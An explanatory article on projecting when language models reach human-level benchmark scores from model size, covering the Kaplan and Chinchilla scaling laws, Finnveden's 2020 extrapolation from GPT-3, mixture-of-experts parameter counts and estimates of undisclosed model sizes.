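# Projecting when AI reaches human level on benchmarks from model size: assumptions and track record

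## What it means to project human-level performance from model size

One way to forecast progress in artificial intelligence is to extrapolate test scores from model size. Developers often build the same kind of language model in several sizes and give every size the same tests. A forecaster plots the scores against size, fits a line or a curve, and extends it beyond the largest model in the data to find the size at which it reaches the human score. The result is a conditional forecast that a model of that size, if somebody trains one, will score about as well as people do. To forecast a date, the forecaster also has to predict when somebody will train a model that large.

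Much of the early data for these projections came from OpenAI's work on GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and plotted their average score on 42 tests against size. They warned readers not to treat that average as a rigorous benchmark, but others still extended the trends. The forum post *Predictions for GPT-N* extrapolated directly from model size, mostly by eye, and its author called it dangerous to extend a trend measured over three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) across many more. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used a less direct method and documented it in enough detail for others to check.

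### The quantities involved

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. They start out random, and training changes them slightly with each batch of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. "Model size" here means the number of parameters.

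Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token.

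Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. If the model gave a probability of 0.25 to the token that came next, its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, which is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Averaging these errors over a large body of text gives the loss. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is easier to picture. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

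A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best known, MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so the expected score from random guessing is 25%.

A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people got on a benchmark, or an estimate of what they would get. MMLU has two. Workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They based the expert estimate on the 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions, and made an educated guess where no such score was available. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter method,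 which is to test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools.

### Two scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of parameters, tokens or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and found that, as long as neither data nor training time held a model back, the loss fell as a power of its size:

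L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss in nats and N the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers the network can process. In words: divide a very large constant by the model's size and raise the result to a small power. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. For 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters the formula gives 2.38, 1.99 and 1.67 nats, so each factor of ten buys a little less than the one before. On a plot with logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, which is much of its appeal to forecasters. The same paper fitted laws of the same form for data and for compute. With D for the number of tokens in the training set, the data law is

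L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

Neither formula has a floor on prediction error, so taken literally, they imply that a large enough model would predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next, and they expected the trend to flatten at some point. They also admitted they had no solid theory of why the laws hold, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws.

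Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in and treated size and data together. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. People call their formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test their conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

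Those constants turned out to be well off, above all the two in the data term. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the printed values fit them badly. Part of the trouble was rounding: shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. The rest came from a fitting routine that had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The refitted version is

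L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with GPT-3's size and token count this gives 1.82 + 0.06 + 0.13, or 2.01 nats. More than half of the avoidable loss comes from the data term, which no increase in parameters can touch, and that is why Chinchilla unsettled forecasts made on size alone. (The figure is not comparable with the losses from Kaplan's formula, because the constants depend on the text and on how it divides into tokens.)

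A formula can describe known models well and still extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits Hoffmann's full data set closely, but that when it is fitted only to the smaller training runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens.

Both laws predict loss, not test scores. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, most of which has nothing to do with any given exam, while a multiple-choice score depends only on whether the model ranks the right option first. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better results on useful language tasks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 models of 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9, 24.9 and 26.0% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, even though Kaplan's formula predicts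 11% lower loss for the 13-billion model than for the 2.7-billion one. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 43.9%.

Loss is still informative about ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss on the same mix of training text have similar capabilities, even when their sizes differ. The link is not always predictable, however, and on some tasks a lower loss does not improve results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes tasks on which scores rise steadily with scale, level off or get worse. Researchers who want to predict scores therefore tend to add a step. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict a loss from model and data size and then a task score from that loss. The simplest projections skip loss and fit a curve directly to the scores.

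### An invented example

Suppose three models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 40, 50 and 60% on a benchmark where people score 90%. How large would a model have to be to match people?

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, so that the three models sit at x = 9, 10 and 11. Each step of one in x is a tenfold increase in size and adds 10 points, so the straight line through the scores is

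score = 40 + 10 × (x − 9)

Setting the score to 90 gives x − 9 = 5, hence x = 14. The projected size is 10^14 parameters, a hundred trillion.

A straight line runs on past 100%, which no score can do. The usual remedy is an S-curve (a logistic or sigmoid curve), which starts flat, rises and flattens again near its maximum. It is easiest to handle through the odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. At 40% the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. At 50% they are 1, and at 60% they are 1.5. Each tenfold increase in size has multiplied the odds by 1.5, and an S-curve between 0 and 100% is what results if that goes on:

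score = 100 / (1 + 1.5^(10 − x))

A score of 90% means odds of 90/10, or 9. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds by 1.5, so reaching 9 takes log 9 / log 1.5 = 5.42 tenfold increases beyond 10 billion parameters. That gives x = 15.42, or about 2.6 × 10^15 parameters, 26 times the size projected with the straight line.

Both curves pass exactly through all three points, so nothing in the data favours either. They also stay close for some way beyond:

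| Parameters | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 70% | 69.2% |
| 10^13 | 80% | 77.1% |
| 10^14 | 90% | 83.5% |
| 10^15 | 100% | 88.4% |
| 10^16 | 110% | 91.9% |

Training a fourth model, ten times larger than the biggest so far, would do little to show which curve is right. The two curves differ by less than one percentage point at that size, and on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the random choice of questions typically shifts a score near 70% by about 1.5 points. Finnveden could not tell from the GPT-3 scores where the curve would bend, so he fitted both shapes.

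Suppose that people score 85% instead of 90%. On the straight line, x falls to 13.5, which is 3.2 × 10^13 parameters, about a third of the earlier answer. On the S-curve, the target odds are 85/15, or 5.67, and log 5.67 / log 1.5 = 4.28, so x = 14.28 and the size is 1.9 × 10^14 parameters, roughly a fourteenth of the earlier answer. The five-point change affects the S-curve projection far more because the curve is nearly flat at these scores, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in size. The projections are also sensitive to the model scores. If the largest model had scored 58% instead of 60%, the best-fitting straight line would have reached 90% at 3.3 × 10^14 parameters, more than three times the original answer.

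Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to date. The straight line reaches a 90% baseline at about 36 times that size, and the S-curve at about 940 times.

Real projections have more data points, and messier ones, but they also look for where a fitted curve crosses the human-level line. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted S-curves to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, using training compute instead of model size. It took 80% as human level and estimated that models would reach it at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a roughly 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even with 36 model sizes rather than three, those two figures differ by a factor of about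 eight.

### Five premises

The arithmetic above is exact. To turn it into a forecast about real models, a forecaster has to accept five premises:

1. Size measures scale: the parameter count can stand in for everything that grows from one model to the next, including training data and compute.
2. Training methods stay fixed: whoever builds the larger model will design and train it in the way that produced the smaller ones.
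3. Scores follow a known curve: the forecaster has the right shape, and it continues to hold beyond the largest model measured.
4. Human level is a fixed line: a single number describes how people do on the benchmark, and it will not have moved by the time the larger model exists.
5. A human-level score means human-level ability: a model that matches people on the benchmark can do the thing the benchmark is meant to measure as well as they can.

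## The 2020 projection from GPT-3, step by step

Finnveden's projection depends on all five premises, though it weakens the first. He related each model's test scores to its loss instead of its size, then used a scaling law to work out the parameters, text and compute needed to lower the loss further. His post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, estimates the compute required and its price but gives no date.

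### The scores

Finnveden took his data from the eight models that Brown and colleagues had trained, each on 300 billion tokens. He used the few-shot results, where the prompt contains solved examples (typically 10 to 100) and the model gets no further training on the task. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories.

| Category | Task | GPT-3's few-shot score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate between English and French, German or Romanian | 40.6 BLEU, German to English |
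| Question answering | Recall facts | 71.2%, TriviaQA |
| Cloze and completion | Finish a passage with the right word or sentence | 79.3%, HellaSwag (people: 95.6%) |
| Winograd-style | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 77.7%, WinoGrande (people: 94.0%) |
| Common sense | Answer questions on everyday physics or school science | 82.8%, PIQA |
| Reading comprehension | Answer questions about a passage | 46.8%, RACE (high school) |
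| SuperGLUE | Eight standard tests of language understanding | 71.8 on average |
| ANLI | Decide whether a hypothesis fits a description | Somewhat above chance (33%) in the last of three rounds |
| Arithmetic | Add, subtract and multiply | 80.2%, three-digit addition |
| Scrambled words | Recover a word from altered letters | About 67%, removing inserted characters |
| SAT analogies | Pick the matching pair of words | 65.2% (college applicants: 57%) |

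(BLEU measures how closely a translation overlaps with reference translations by people, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

### Why he did not plot scores against size

The problem was training every model on the same number of tokens. By the scaling law Finnveden used, the compute-efficient amount of text is about 1.5 billion tokens for the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, and about 310 billion for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. So GPT-3 trained on almost exactly the efficient amount, while the smallest model trained on 200 times its own.

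The extra text made the small models better than efficiently trained models of the same size. A line through the GPT-3 models' scores therefore starts too high and climbs too slowly, so it underestimates how much a larger model would gain if its developers increased the data along with the size.

Plotting against loss gets around this as long as two models with the same loss do about equally well on the tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on less. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption of his procedure. He was happy to make it because loss seemed an excellent predictor of test performance and he hoped that deviations on single benchmarks would average out.

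A finding by Kaplan and colleagues supports him. When they tested models on kinds of text that were not in the training data, the models' loss depended almost entirely on their loss on the kind of text they were trained on. It made no difference how long a model had trained, or how close it was to the point where more training stops helping. But this result covers only loss on other text, and exam scores could still behave differently.

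### Putting 11 kinds of test on one scale

A score of 50% is no better than guessing on a test with two options per question, and well above guessing on a test with four. To make the categories comparable, Finnveden normalised the scores:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Chance is the score a model would get by answering randomly or by always giving the most common answer. Where a human score had been published, he assumed the maximum was about 5% above it.

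WinoGrande, for example, has two options per question, so chance is 50%. People scored 94%. If "5% above" means five percentage points above the human score, the maximum is 99%, and GPT-3's 77.7% becomes 27.7/49, or 0.57. The human score becomes 44/49, or 0.90, which is well short of the top of the scale.

He described the normalisation as quite rough. On HellaSwag, five points above the human score would exceed 100%, so the rule cannot hold exactly there. For translation, he found no good data on the maximum and somewhat arbitrarily guessed 55 BLEU. Brown and colleagues listed specialised systems for six language directions, and the highest score among them was 45.6. GPT-3's German-to-English score of 40.6 is 0.74 on the normalised scale if the maximum is 55, but it would be 0.90 with a maximum of 45, making the same translations look much closer to the maximum.

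Finnveden next averaged over categories instead of benchmarks. Arithmetic has 10 benchmarks, while the mean is about 4.5 per category, so arithmetic would make up about a fifth of a plain average. GPT-3 was also far better at arithmetic than the next-largest model, and in a plain average that one jump makes overall progress appear to speed up at the end. Weighting the eleven categories equally removes most of this effect. Finnveden thought this was better but hardly ideal, because SAT analogies, a single unusual benchmark, then counts as much as all of SuperGLUE.

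In most categories, scores rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell, with similar rates and similar start and end points. He noted that this similarity arises partly because researchers pick tasks that are suitably hard for the models of the day.

### From loss back to parameters, data and compute

To extend those lines, he needed to know what a lower loss would cost. He took a formula from Kaplan and colleagues that combines size and data:

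L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the parameter count N grows, and the second as the token count D grows. The fitted constants are N_c = 6.4 × 10^13, D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103.

Many combinations of N and D give the same loss. One pass through the data costs about 6ND operations, so the cheapest combination is the one with the smallest product ND. A given loss fixes the sum of the two bracketed terms, and a little calculus shows that ND is smallest when the data term is α_N/α_D, or 0.74, times the size term. Data then has to grow as the 0.74th power of size. Substituting this back into the formula gives the parameters and tokens needed for any loss:

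N = 1.35 × 10^14 / L^13.2

D = 4.24 × 10^13 / L^9.71

Multiplying the two together, and by 6, gives the compute:

FLOP = 3.4 × 10^28 / L^22.9

Because the exponent is large, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 9.6%. The large exponent is also why he plotted scores against the logarithm of the loss. These formulas are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so a forecaster can relabel the horizontal axis in parameters, tokens, FLOP or dollars without refitting the curves.

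Kaplan and colleagues had also published a more optimistic law that predicts loss directly from compute, with loss falling 11% for each tenfold increase. Finnveden did not use it because it contradicts their law for data at large scale. Under the compute law, an efficient developer spends most of any extra compute on a bigger model and only about doubles the number of tokens for each tenfold increase in compute. But the data law limits how low the loss can go on a given amount of text, and at some point the compute law predicts a loss below that limit.

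Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. They warned that small changes in the exponents could shift those numbers by a factor of ten either way. The crossing was close enough to be a problem for anyone extrapolating from GPT-3, whose training had used more than a third of that compute.

They conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Finnveden instead favoured the explanation that larger models need fewer passes through the data because they learn more from each token, and that the compute law reflects this reduction. The reduction has to end when one pass is enough, because a model cannot learn from text it has not been trained on. Beyond that point, the size-and-data formula with a single pass should give the right amount of compute. He used this formula for the whole axis and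 expected it to be more accurate above the crossing than below.

Below the crossing, the formula underestimates training compute because it counts one pass where a model needs several. GPT-3's real training compute was about six times what the formula gives for the loss it reached. The formula gives a loss of 1.66 for GPT-3's actual size and token count. For one-sixth of GPT-3's compute, it gives a loss of about 1.8, with a model of some 60 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The rightmost point on his graphs therefore shows GPT-3's scores at the position of a model trained with much less compute.

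He thought the formula was unlikely to understate compute for larger models by more than that factor of six. The constants add further uncertainty, because a slightly different set from the same paper raised his final compute estimates by a factor of two to five.

### Straight lines and S-curves

Finnveden expected scores to follow some kind of S-curve, rising fastest as a model picks up rules of thumb. He had a mathematical reason to expect a slow approach to the maximum. Near the top of a logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of compute, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor each time compute is multiplied by a fixed amount. The error therefore follows a power law in compute, the same form as the scaling laws for loss.

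When scores are noisy, locating the bend takes many data points beyond the steepest part of the curve. He did not have them, so he fitted both shapes.

| | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The same gain for each equal step in the logarithm of the loss | Logistic from 0 to 100%, steepest at 50% |
| Categories not extrapolated | Arithmetic, scrambled words, ANLI | ANLI |
| Expected error | Too fast above 90% | Too slow, if anything |
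| His judgement | Possibly decent up to about 90% | The more sensible median guess |

Progress probably slows before the maximum, so the straight line rises too fast near the end. He worried that the S-curve slows too early. A logistic curve climbs fastest at 50%, then slows to 64% of that rate at 80% and 36% at 90%. The actual scores still looked quite straight, and he thought they might stay that way until 80 or 90%. He called this speculation and said the error could go in either direction.

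Three categories did not fit the common pattern, including arithmetic and scrambled words. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems only half the time, and other arithmetic problems less than 10% of the time. Finnveden also saw a late rise in performance on scrambled words, although Brown and colleagues described that improvement as generally smooth.

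He attributed both to narrowness, because once a model learns the method, it can apply it repeatedly. For scrambled words, another possible reason is that the models read tokens, which average about 0.7 words each, so they have to work out which letters a token contains before they can rearrange them.

ANLI is difficult by design. In each of three rounds, researchers asked workers to write questions that would fool a model, then trained a new model on those questions. Every model smaller than GPT-3 scored at chance. On the third round's questions, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best existing system, and Finnveden took this to mean that it had only just started on an S-curve. A single point above chance is almost no evidence about the slope, and he did not extrapolate ANLI with either shape.

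All three categories stayed in the overall average. Leaving them out of the straight-line projections was reasonable, since a line through a long flat stretch and one jump would mean little. As a result, the individual projections cover only the eight categories with the steadiest trends.

### The forecast

Finnveden's main conclusion was that close-to-optimal performance on these benchmarks would require increasing compute at least about 1,000 times, at a cost of around $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if a 100-fold increase had been enough, but thought a 10,000-fold increase might be. If developers simply kept scaling up the same kind of model, he thought they would more likely than not get there with a 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold increase, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion.

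He then estimated that better software would cut the cost perhaps tenfold, to $10–100 billion, after allowing for possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of data. He expected cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years to reduce it further, to about $1–10 billion.

The software discount rested on a guess that architectures or training methods might become 10 to 100 times more compute-efficient within five years. He set this against the chance that poorer data would make training up to ten times more expensive. For hardware, the price of computation had fallen tenfold every three to four years over the previous four or five decades, but only tenfold in total over the most recent 12 years.

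The starting point for those orders of magnitude could be GPT-3's real compute or the sixfold lower figure at the rightmost point of his graphs. The dollar amounts fit the first. He assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, so a billion dollars bought 2.4 × 10^26, about 760 times GPT-3's real compute but some 4,600 times the lower figure. Counting from the real compute, his formulas give:

| Increase over GPT-3 | Compute (FLOP) | Cost at his 2020 price | Parameters | Tokens |
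|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 × 10^23 | $1.3 million | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 3.2 × 10^26 | $1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3.2 × 10^28 | $130 billion | 130 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 3.2 × 10^29 | $1.3 trillion | 480 trillion | 110 trillion |

Counting from the rightmost point instead would make every threshold six times lower, putting the one for five orders of magnitude at 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That difference is large enough to change whether a later model counts as early or late.

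The bottom rows also require a lot of text. Common Crawl, the largest public collection, held a little over a trillion tokens by Finnveden's estimate. He listed further sources, including books, video and private email, and thought developers could collect at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl if there was enough economic interest. The more-likely-than-not range requires about 40 to 110 times as much as Common Crawl.

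"Close to optimal" is a stricter target than human level. The maximum score is above the human score by construction, and people score about 0.90 on WinoGrande. On an S-curve, getting from 50% to 95% takes about a third more orders of magnitude of compute than getting from 50% to 90%. His forecast for human-level scores would therefore have had an earlier date and a lower training cost. He also didn't define "close to optimal" with a number, so people could disagree about when a model has reached it.

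Finnveden presented all of this as tentative. He wrote that extrapolations get much less reliable the further they go, and that the important ones lay beyond the next hundredfold increase in compute. He later compared the projection with newer models in two follow-ups, both in the sequence *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.

### What he thought high scores would mean

Models often answer benchmark questions by using statistical regularities in them, without the reasoning that people would use and assume a machine needs too. This makes it hard to tell how impressive a high score is, so Finnveden would not have been very impressed by a model that reached human level on one of these benchmarks after being trained specifically for it.

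He would have been much more impressed by a single model that matched people on almost all of them with no more than 100 examples of each. With so few examples, a model has less opportunity to learn the quirks of a particular dataset, and a model that could do all these tasks could probably do many others, including some with economic value.

Even so, his best guess was that such a model would still be a lot worse than people at many important things. None of the benchmarks tests the limits of human ability, so no score on them could be direct evidence of superhuman performance. He also thought high scores would be little help in judging a model's long-term planning, deep understanding of particular people, or ability to come up with new scientific ideas.

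He expected near-optimal scores to be more than enough to automate specific jobs such as customer service, routine personal-assistant work, and research assistance like copy-editing and finding citations. Deployment could still take years, and he doubted that such scores would be enough to automate most human economic activity.

Finnveden also estimated running costs, assuming that the price per token would rise in proportion to a model's size. GPT-3 cost one cent per 250 tokens in 2020, so a model about 180 times larger, with some 30 trillion parameters, would cost a cent per word, about the same as paying someone $10 an hour to read or write 15 words a minute. Models in the five-to-six range would cost roughly 4 to 15 cents per word. He expected better hardware and algorithms to bring the cost below one cent per word by the time anyone built such a model.

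## Is parameter count the right measure of scale?

Finnveden plotted scores against loss because GPT-3 models of every size had trained on 300 billion tokens. AI21's Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) also trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) trained on 270 billion tokens. To test whether such models were too big for their training compute, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

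| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total predicted loss (nats) | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE (high school) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

The loss figures come from the refitted Chinchilla formula. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.031 nats, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.057. Chinchilla, the smaller model, also did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. The split between size and text does not explain the whole gap, since Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text.

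The same formula predicts different losses for models of equal size, depending on how much data they are trained on. With 70 billion parameters, the predicted loss is 2.03 after 300 billion tokens, 1.97 after 1.4 trillion and 1.93 after 15 trillion. An infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would still have a loss of 1.95, and the 70-billion-parameter model would get below that after about 4 trillion tokens. These figures are extrapolations, because the formula was fitted only to smaller models. But developers have trained pairs of models that differ in this way. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, cites Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which are the same size, though Meta used more compute to train Llama 3.

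### What the correction did to earlier forecasts

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. In a direct test at 10^21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann's team recommended, beat one with 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan's team recommended.

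The Chinchilla team attributed its disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the parameters as training goes on. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for every model and read off losses partway through. A model stopped partway has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end there, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead points out that Kaplan's team left embeddings out of its parameter counts and used small models. Embeddings are a large share of a small model's parameters, about half when the rest of the network has 10 million. Simulating small models with the Chinchilla formula and counting their parameters Kaplan's way nearly reproduces Kaplan's result.

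Later analyses support the revised advice. One of Hoffmann's three methods implied about 70 tokens per parameter rather than the 20 used for Chinchilla, but Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit and got about 20 from that method too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms the advice after varying the analysis in several ways. However, the best ratio depends on the training text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better text called for fewer tokens per parameter.

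This changed what the GPT-3 scores meant for forecasters. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model of 15 billion parameters. Only the 13-billion-parameter model was close to that size. The smallest model had about 120 times the recommended text, while GPT-3 itself had about a twelfth of the 3.7 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for its size. Finnveden had believed that GPT-3 was trained on almost exactly the right amount of data.

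For a thousandfold increase in compute over GPT-3, his equations gave 9 trillion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens, which would take 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.2 × 10^26. The required parameter count falls by a factor of eight but the required compute by a factor of only 2.3, so the error affected a forecast stated in parameters much more than one stated in compute.

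The correction also made the need for training text a bigger obstacle. At 100,000 times GPT-3's compute, a model would need 41 trillion tokens under Finnveden's equations and about 330 trillion under the 20-to-1 rule.

### Total and active parameters

So far, size has meant one number per model, but a mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active. Parts of the network have many alternative versions, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters the model uses for a given token.

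Training compute depends on the number of active parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the same data, 33 times as much. A forecaster plotting the first model by size could justify using either 30 billion or a trillion.

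In 2021, Google's Switch Transformer had about 1.7 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. But it was a mixture-of-experts model and needed relatively little compute for its size, so its scores didn't show how a GPT-3 ten times larger would perform.

The largest open-weight models of 2026 use a mixture-of-experts design. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion total parameters and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 at about a trillion each. But in their critique of the paper, Benjamin and Lawrence point out that active parameter counts cluster at roughly 10 to 40 billion among the 37 open mixture-of-experts models Li used. A trillion-parameter model may therefore use only a few percent of its parameters on any one token.

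Whether total or active parameter count better predicts ability depends on the ability. Li tested how well models recall obscure facts and found that total parameter count accounted for 67% of the variation in their scores and active count for 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think the gap is partly an artefact, because active counts vary so little that they could hardly explain much. When they compared typical errors in predicting a model's size, the errors were only slightly smaller for total parameters than for active ones. They still agree with Li that a mixture-of-experts model recalls facts about as well as a dense model with the same total parameter count.

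### Estimating undisclosed sizes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer them.

The speed and price at which a company serves a model give a clue to its size. Chips have to read parameters from memory to produce each token, so larger models are slower or more expensive to run. In December 2024, Erdil, then at Epoch AI, noted that OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Using a model of serving costs on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour, he estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or 200 billion parameters, but warned that he could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate depends on the company's profit margin, the hardware, the number of requests the chips handle at once and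 the numerical precision of the parameters, which outsiders can't see directly.

Li estimates a model's size from its factual knowledge. He wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, down to the founding years of minor institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. He gave them to 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. He can then use this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size.

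| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74–753 billion |

Even these intervals are too narrow for the largest models, because only two of the open releases used for calibration reach a trillion parameters. The figure for Opus 4.8 is a lower bound, because recent Claude models often decline to answer when unsure and the scoring counts a refusal as not knowing. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its score by 17.3 points, enough to make it look 12 times larger on Li's line, although the average gain across 30 pairs was only 2.3 points.

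The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that it raised negative scores to zero in each tier, although the paper said it did not. That version penalised wrong answers, and small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores and narrowed the gaps between models. Each extra point then implied a larger increase in size. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for example because several researchers shared a name. With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion. They presented this as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, not as the true size. Li's revision stopped penalising wrong answers and removed 89 questions, which gave an estimate of 4.7 trillion.

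Estimates with errors this large are a poor check on a projection. In the invented example above, where each tenfold increase in size added ten points, an error of a factor of 3.2 in size changes the projected score by five points either way. Many recorded sizes are even less certain. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes Epoch AI's figures with 90% ranges of a factor of 3 either way for confident entries, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. The same labels cover training compute, so using compute instead of size does not remove the problem.

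### Growth, decline and renewed growth

A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have expected frontier models to keep getting larger, and for a few years they did.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Developer |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Developer |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | About 200 billion | Erdil's estimate |
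| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | About 400 billion | Erdil's estimate |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Developer |
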